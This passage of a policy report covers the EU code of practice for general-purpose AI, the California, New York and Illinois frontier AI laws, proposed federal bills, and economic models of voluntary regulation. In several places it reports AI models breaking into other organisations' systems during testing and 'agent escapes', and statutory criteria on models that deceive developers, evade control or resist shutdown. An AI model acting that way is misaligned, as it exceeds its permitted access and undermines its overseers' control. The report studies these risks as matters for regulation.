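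The rules on elicitation are also stricter than a promise to test. The tester must give the model at least as much help as a realistic attacker could and try to prevent it from deliberately underperforming. The rules refer to "state-of-the-art" methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers accept, so the minimum should rise as testing improves. If a particular cyber range became the best available test, a signatory would need a good reason to use an easier one. Over time, signatories could come to use the same test even if the code doesn't specify it.

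Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, the methods, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

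The provider decides whether to proceed and does not need a licence from the AI Office. It must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on sale, but a provider acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. Customers might therefore already be using a model by the time the AI Office disagrees with the decision to release it.

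The code requires less public disclosure than companies promised at Seoul, where they agreed to release the details of their thresholds. It requires only summaries, and only if publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The regulator, however, sees much more than it would under a voluntary agreement.

### Who signed

Arab48 reports that the Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. The companies had a practical reason to sign, because providers that don't must find their own way to prove compliance.

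xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, in July 2025. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and it objected in particular to the copyright rules. Jackson and colleagues had found no cyber threshold in xAI's own framework, so the chapter it accepted requires more of it than its earlier policy did.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. His second objection has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, forecasts or five-day deadlines. But the Act still applies to Meta, which must show the Commission that it meets Article 55 for any of its models with systemic risk.

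The drafters worried more about which companies the rules would cover than about who would sign. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update that figure or consider thresholds that account for capability.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or fine them, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

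Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. A fine can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it is building secure environments to test the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

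Those tests may matter more for a shared definition than anything in the code. If the Commission runs the same evaluation on models from several providers, it will have a common test. If it then tells a provider that its tier is too high, it will have begun to set a common threshold. But it needs the staff to do this. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the drafters recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit, and that the EU introduced a new enforcement team of 38 in July 2026.

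The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set on safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and another on copyright and training data. The Commission can make such requests under Article 91 and, if the answers are insufficient, conduct its own evaluation of a model under Article 92. More than 30 companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq attributes that number to the copyright set alone, however, so it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety.

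In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their models had attacked other organisations during testing. It asked how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

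The Commission had received both companies' replies by 24 November and had imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that unnamed sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a decision that any provider had broken Article 55.

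These cases may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. The code is broader, since signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. A company could therefore break a commitment in the code without clearly breaking the law.

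The reported questions concern incidents, security, monitoring and outside evaluation, and none covers whether a provider has set its tiers at the right level. Uuk describes an open letter about a related problem, from three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and the signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including evaluation results.

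### Standards that could fix a test or a cut-off

A harmonised standard could specify what the code leaves out, such as a named cyber range, a number of runs and a number of successes. No such standard for dangerous capabilities appears to exist yet. The lawyer Mätzler wrote on 2 December 2026, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, that the AI Office expected providers to prepare by signing the code or complying with its three chapters another way.

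The European Commission has begun to explain parts of the code in more detail. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment on who within a company manages systemic risk and includes a detailed checklist. Stelling and colleagues found that governance was also the area with the best existing practice for companies to copy. A comparable checklist for risk tiers would be harder to write because it would have to specify what makes a tier measurable and when a risk stops being acceptable.

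### Whether voluntary practice became law

The code is arguably the clearest path from voluntary practice to law. Leading companies invented safety frameworks, more companies promised them at Seoul, and a regulator that can impose fines now treats such a framework as a way to meet a legal duty. A company that broke its Seoul promise risked embarrassment, but if a signatory of the code ignores its own framework, the Commission can use that as evidence in an investigation under Article 55.

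The reply is that the Act already required providers to assess and reduce systemic risk when the drafters started work, and it provided for a code to fill in the details. Providers would have that duty even if nobody had met at Seoul, and they signed the code because the duty existed. On this view, the EU made a law and then consulted the industry about how to carry it out, as regulators often do.

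The reply is right about the duty, but it doesn't explain the form that compliance took. The drafters adopted the companies' own method, including its main weakness, which is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. They could instead have set common limits on risk, as aviation regulators do, or required the same tests of every company. Voluntary practice seems to have strongly influenced how Europe regulated these models, though it had little effect on whether Europe did so. Even Meta, which rejected the code, may end up showing the Commission the safety framework it published after Seoul.

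## State laws and bills in Congress

Three American states require AI developers to have a safety framework, whereas European providers use theirs to show that they meet broader duties under the AI Act. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December and rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's law, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. The three laws define catastrophic risk in the same words but let each developer decide which capabilities could create such a risk. Some members of Congress want a federal agency to make that decision, but none of their proposals has become law.

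### What the three laws require

The laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In the bill's findings, California's legislature conceded that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require another law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

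A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

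The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these duties almost word for word. The laws differ mainly in timing, enforcement and audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
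| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

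The deadlines apply to few events, because the laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. A developer would probably not have to report such a break-in if it injured nobody and the model had not deceived the developer.

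A large developer can be fined for missing a report, making a misleading statement or failing to follow its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, while the European maximum is €15 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses for these duties cover only large developers.

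#### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside audits but includes no promise to publish them.

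The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the company's thresholds are too high, so an auditor could find that a company fully complied with a lax framework.

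Even so, the audit fills a gap in enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. An auditor with access to internal documents is a more dependable source.

### California's laws on outside evaluators

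On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the date of approval.

Neither law appears to require developers to have their models tested. A news article on the website of Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the result as infrastructure for a "voluntary third-party review system". SB 53 requires large developers only to describe how they approach outside assessment, so a company could describe an approach that makes little use of outsiders.

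An earlier version of SB 813 might have done more to establish a common definition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have set up a state commission to write minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for assessing models. The enacted law instead directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process for qualifying and regulating evaluators. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

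### The definition of catastrophic risk

Under all three laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
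- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

With these figures, the laws define how much harm counts as severe, which the Frontier Model Forum had left to its members. But they give no number for how likely the harm must be, so one company could regard a yearly chance of 1 in 100 as material and another a chance of 1 in 10,000.

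The cyber clause is also narrower than many company thresholds. On its face, it concerns models that act largely alone, while Amazon's threshold, for example, concerns the help a model gives a moderately skilled attacker. If a criminal gang used a model to write its tools but directed the attack itself, the attack might cause more than $1 billion in losses and still fall outside the statutory definition, because humans were in charge. A court might read "meaningful human oversight" differently.

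The definition's baseline is stricter than those in some company policies. It excludes information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exclude a weapons risk by arguing that a rival's chatbot would give the same answer, though it could still consider rivals when deciding which safeguards to apply.

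#### One model, two lawful classifications

The size of the harm is fixed, but the developer chooses the capability threshold, the test and the cut-off. Suppose two large developers each have a model with the same abilities. Each model scores 45 per cent on a practical virology exam, on which specialists average 40 per cent. In a trial, novices who use either model write laboratory plans 1.7 times as good as those of novices who use only the internet.

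Under Company A's framework, a model counts as dangerous if it matches the average specialist on the exam. Company B's framework uses the trial instead, and a model counts as dangerous only if the plans are at least twice as good. A must classify the model as dangerous and limit it to vetted customers, while B may classify the same model as safe and sell it to anyone. Both companies comply with all three laws if they publish and follow their frameworks and summarize their results.

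If A then sold the model to the public without changing its framework, it could face a penalty for breaking its own rule, while B could legally sell the model to the same customers. A stricter framework exposes a company to more legal risk, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that the law caused the change, because the company gave a different reason and the framework it must follow under the law is probably its separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

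If B set a threshold that no model could ever reach, the attorney general might argue that B had not really defined one, or that its statements about catastrophic risk were misleading. But the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and B could defend a twofold cut-off as both reasonable and chosen in good faith. Anthropic had preregistered a twofold increase as a signal in similar trials.

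Outsiders might not learn B's cut-off. The laws require a company to describe its approach to defining thresholds but not to publish each test and passing score, and they let it redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. New York's law requires a description "in detail", and the state's new oversight office can consider requiring further disclosures. More disclosure could make cut-offs easier to compare, but it would not make them the same.

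From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" in the state's law, which determine who is covered. The department does not have to recommend a common capability threshold.

### What the states took from voluntary practice

The legislatures' own findings are the best evidence that voluntary practice shaped these laws. California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislature made nearly the same findings.

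At Seoul, companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds and safeguards. They had already promised the White House to involve outside testers, protect model weights and report publicly on their models. The state laws cover all of these subjects. They also let companies meet the duty to report on a release by publishing system cards, as companies were already doing.

But the findings show that voluntary practice led to legislation partly because some developers did not report fully. California also credited a group of experts it had convened, and the law adopted key elements of the group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Companies supplied much of the method that the experts and legislators decided to make compulsory.

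At Seoul, companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The state laws require a large developer to explain how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but they don't make the Seoul promise a general duty. The promise is enforceable only if a company puts it in its framework and keeps it there.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion spread from one state to the next and do not come from the White House or Seoul commitments. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she had objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity".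 The state senate passed the replacement by 58 votes to 1, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The New York and California laws now have the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois act has no findings about voluntary frameworks, so its link to them is through the other two states' laws. Dougherty (2026) describes it as part of a state-driven national standard, and lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* that its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Daily Herald reported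 that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Both companies already published frameworks, so the bill required little new of them apart from the audit.

The laws could also give future voluntary standards some legal force, because they require each large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning agreed on a common cut-off, each large developer would have to explain publicly how it had applied that cut-off or why it had chosen a different one.

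### The federal proposals

In Congress, the main proposals differ most in who would decide that a model is dangerous.

| Proposal | Who would define dangerous capability | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department by regulation, with the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewing each model | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | None reported |
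| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, when deciding whether a risk is imminent and catastrophic | Emergency order from the Secretary | A planned revision would displace only weaker state laws |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress would fix the size of harm; evaluators, Commerce and a judge would apply it | Court order at Commerce's request | Would displace some state laws |
| Cantwell's framework | The standards agency NIST | Not yet decided | None reported |

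#### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and release plans, before first releasing them or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

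The bill would make something like the voluntary review in President Trump's June order a legal duty and extend it to weapons. It would not necessarily produce a public definition of dangerous capability, because that would depend on what Commerce, the NSA and the Defense Department chose to include in the regulations, which Commerce would write in coordination with the other two.

The bill also allows the developer to deploy the model if the government misses its review deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a shortage of staff at the NSA could allow a dangerous model to be released without a finished review.

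#### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026 with support from both parties. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order to restrict or suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented "an imminent catastrophic risk".

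That month Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also published a broader discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It used the states' figures of 50 people and $1 billion and likewise asked developers to publish the thresholds they had chosen, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Penalties could reach $1 million a day. It is unclear how much of this draft the FRONTIER Act repeats. If it keeps the section on thresholds, developers would still classify their own models in ordinary cases, and the Secretary would judge them independently only in an emergency.

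#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has privately shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and its models, and would have to report imminent risks of the listed kinds within 72 hours. Under the policy framework behind the draft, the rules would cover only developers that build very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research.

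The draft takes some of its wording from California. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

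The state laws use the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to help determine which risks a developer must manage and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government can stop a model. The Commerce Department might have strong evidence that a model could help make a weapon but struggle to prove that an attack of that size was near. A judge would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but the government would face a high burden of proof in a field with few past catastrophes to use as evidence.

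#### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles on 7 October without legislative text. Under them, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside organisations would test the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Models that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" would receive closer review. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models can help with weapons, while outside testers might be better at finding models that deceive their operators.

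Earlier in 2026, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill that would write NIST's AI standards centre into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Her new framework would make compliance with standards compulsory. Of the four proposals, hers most clearly assigns the writing of common standards to a public technical agency. Nobody has yet written the bill that would determine whether those standards include a cut-off for each dangerous capability.

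#### A ban based on listed abilities

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed listing dangerous abilities in statute. Crowell & Moring report that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of "superintelligence" and pause advanced development until Congress creates a federal agency for AI risks. The criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to access secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

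A list in the statute would be public, and an agency could not quietly rewrite it. But these criteria still need a test and a cut-off. Speeding up research by 5 per cent is very different from doubling its pace, and Anthropic has had trouble applying even its own definition of doubling.

### Where the proposals stand after the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January. Bills that haven't passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

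The result makes compulsory rules more likely but not certain. Trump remains president, and the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. They also lack the 60 Senate votes usually needed to end debate. A law would therefore need support from Republicans and probably from Trump. His June order ruled out using its testing framework as authority for mandatory licences.

Some Republicans, including Lawler and Obernolte, support binding rules, but the main bipartisan effort, the FRONTIER Act, was under strain by December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

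### Whether federal law should displace state law

Trahan also changed how the FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, state law. Her June draft with Obernolte would have displaced state laws on the development of AI models for three years. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Her later version would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. It is unclear whether this change is why Obernolte has not signed on.

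Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from having to follow different rules in every state. Roll Call reported that Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said a federal standard would need to address the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), also describes an emerging patchwork.

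State laws on frontier safety are so far quite similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. A company could satisfy most of their duties by adopting one framework, meeting the 72-hour deadline and undergoing the Illinois audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the other two states have no equivalent of that audit. The stronger argument for preemption is that future laws in other states may not follow this model.

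Opponents fear that Congress would replace the state laws with something weaker and stop states from improving on it. Roll Call reported that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the June draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

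All three states have left room for a compromise, since they can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own. Illinois can accept it in place of the whole act if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. California and Illinois have also barred their cities from regulating how frontier developers manage these risks, so they evidently see some value in uniform rules.

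The state laws don't contain a shared definition of dangerous capability, so preemption would not remove one. If Congress adopted the June draft's approach, developers would go on choosing their own thresholds. States would also be unable to try out a common threshold for three years, if a court treated such a rule as regulating development.

### Whether review before release should be compulsory

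Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing cannot replace national security oversight. He said in November that the government should be "actually looking at these models before they're deployed", and that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to do the job alone. His argument has some support, since Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro before sharing it with UK AISI, and the institute could not prevent this. A legal duty would also cover developers that never sign voluntary agreements.

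The argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, so an emergency power that the government uses only after release may come too late.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, argues for starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can and because transparency holds developers to their own safety commitments. The pace of change is a good reason not to write a particular cyber range into a statute, since models may soon outgrow it. It is a weaker objection to review by an agency that can update its tests, though the agency would need to do so quickly.

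Compulsory review would also give officials considerable power over products. If the NSA could make release depend on recommendations based on secret tests, a company might have no practical way to challenge a mistake, and officials could favour one company over another. Anthropic's draft addresses this by requiring a judge's approval. Congress could also let developers appeal to judges or technical experts with security clearances, so that the NSA's view wouldn't be final.

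A further weakness of the American AI Security Act is that it would require the review only when a company is ready to release a model, so the review would miss any harm the model had done before then. The Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems did so during testing. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover development and internal use, and the state laws already require large developers to assess the risks of internal use.

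## When voluntary agreements lead to law: two older examples

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but the prospect of a law can still influence companies. Executives who expect a costly rule may accept a cheaper voluntary measure to avoid it. Economists have studied this bargain since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control, where governments and industries have made hundreds of voluntary agreements.

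### The threat of regulation

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator that offers a polluting company an agreement while the legislature may impose a rule if the two fail to agree. In the simplest version, the company accepts if

cost of the voluntary measure ≤ probability of a rule × cost of the rule.

If a rule would cost the company $100 million and has a 30 per cent chance of passing, the company will spend up to $30 million to avoid it. At 80 per cent it will spend up to $80 million. This assumes that the company cares only about the average outcome and that signing removes the threat completely.

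In a related working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli conclude that a single company and a regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, Segerson (2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when combined with a strong threat.

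An agreement that benefits both sides can still be weak. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of lecture slides from a Delhi college, has an example in which cutting pollution by *a* units gives the public a benefit of 100*a* − *a*². (The slides print *a*²/2, but their answers are correct only for *a*².) Each unit costs the company 20 under a law and 10 under an agreement, because an agreement lets it choose the cheapest method. The best law would require 40 units and give a net benefit of 1,600. If the law has an even chance of passing, the regulator can expect a net benefit of 800 without an agreement, and the company can expect to pay 400. The regulator therefore gains from any agreement above 10 units, and the company will accept up to 40. A company that bargains well could end up cutting only slightly more than 10 units, about a quarter of what the law would have required.

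Companies may also act without the threat of a law. In *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches To Food Safety* (1998), Segerson also considers what a food company gains from customers who prefer safer products and from a lower risk of paying for an outbreak. If safety measures bring in $10 million in extra sales revenue and reduce the chance of a $1 billion outbreak from 5 to 2 per cent, they are worth $40 million to the company even if no law is in prospect. She finds that these incentives work best where consumers and producers perceive the risk correctly. They probably work less well for dangerous AI capabilities, because the victims of a cyberattack, like those of pollution, need not be customers of the company whose model helped the attacker.

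The bargain is harder when the threat covers a whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate this with two identical companies that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut their total to 16 and will tax both companies at $4 a unit unless they reach the target voluntarily. The table shows their profits in dollars, with Company 1's first.

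| | Company 2 joins | Company 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 joins | 96 and 96 | 84 and 100 |
| Company 1 stays out | 100 and 84 | 64 and 64 |

Each company would prefer the other to do all the work, but either would rather do it alone and earn $84 than pay the tax and earn $64. So one joins, the other free-rides, and they still meet the target. With a stricter target of 12 units, a company acting alone would earn $36, the same as under the tax for that target, so it would gain nothing by volunteering. A lenient standard for frontier AI might likewise survive with only a few signatories, while a strict one would give each developer a reason to wait for its rivals.

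### When a voluntary measure makes a law less likely

The chance of a law is fixed in these models, but companies can change it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett point out that citizens must spend time and money to get a law passed. If a campaign would cost them 10 and the law would bring them benefits of 25, they will campaign. But if the companies first volunteer measures worth 16 to the public, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost.

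The public can even be better off. In this example it ends up with 16, compared with 15 after paying for a successful campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also find evidence that companies respond to the threat, since releases of toxic chemicals fell as membership in conservation groups rose.

The two effects can follow each other. Companies adopt a voluntary measure because a law is likely, the measure makes the law less likely, and the companies then have less reason to maintain the measure. In California, the legislature cited the companies' own safety frameworks as a reason to make reporting compulsory, which doesn't quite fit either effect. The companies had shown that the practice was feasible, which made it easier to require by law.

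Governments face a similar choice when they deal with one another. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an arrangement hard if its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party has authority to apply them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. States often prefer soft arrangements because they are easier to conclude, intrude less on sovereignty and allow for uncertainty about the problem. A soft arrangement may harden as its members learn what they want to require of each other, but Abbott and Snidal don't treat soft law only as a stage on the way to hard law. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, consider that hard and soft law may work against each other, as well as serve as alternatives or complements.

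Precision and legal force can also vary independently. The American state laws on frontier AI are binding but let each developer set its own thresholds. The Australia Group's definitions are precise, but no member is legally obliged to adopt them.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group is an informal arrangement of governments that coordinate their controls on exports useful for making chemical or biological weapons. In 1984 United Nations investigators found that chemical weapons had been used against Iran in its war with Iraq. Iraq had bought many of the materials for its weapons through ordinary trade. Several governments restricted such exports, but they restricted different chemicals, so a buyer refused in one country could try another. Australia proposed a meeting to make the controls more uniform, and 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels in June 1985. The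 group has no founding treaty and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union.

Members agree on common lists by consensus, usually at an annual meeting, after their technical experts discuss the proposals. The lists cover precursors (chemicals that can be made into weapons), pathogens and toxins, and equipment for producing them. Each government then puts the changes into its own law. In the United States, the Commerce Department amends its export regulations. The European Union updates an annex to its regulation on dual-use goods, which applies directly in every member state. A company that ships a listed chemical without the required licence can face penalties, although the list began as an agreement with no legal force.

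The American rules that add items to the export regulations cite the Australia Group meeting or decision behind the change, and other members add the same items to their own laws. This is much better evidence that a voluntary agreement led to law than the similar wording of the White House commitments and President Biden's executive order.

This was possible partly because a list can identify most of the items. A chemical has a known structure and a registry number, so two laboratories that analyse the same drum should get the same answer. For equipment, the group can set a size threshold. It lists fermenters, the vessels in which companies grow microbes, with a capacity of 20 litres or more. The threshold was 100 litres until 2002, and members could lower it without redefining a fermenter.

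The members are also governments, which can change export law themselves, and most already had licensing systems that they could add an item to. The consequences of listing an item are fairly mild, too, because it is not banned and an exporter with a legitimate customer can apply for a licence. Members deal with free-riding by agreeing to consult one another before they approve a sale that another member has recently refused.

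The group's wording is less exact when it describes what something can do. Its lists cover some genes from dangerous microbes if the genes pose a significant hazard to health or could make another organism more harmful. Scientists might disagree about which genes qualify, much as developers disagree about what counts as "significant" help with a weapon. The lists settle most cases, but members also apply a rule based on the buyer's purpose, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are meant for a weapons programme.

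### Responsible Care

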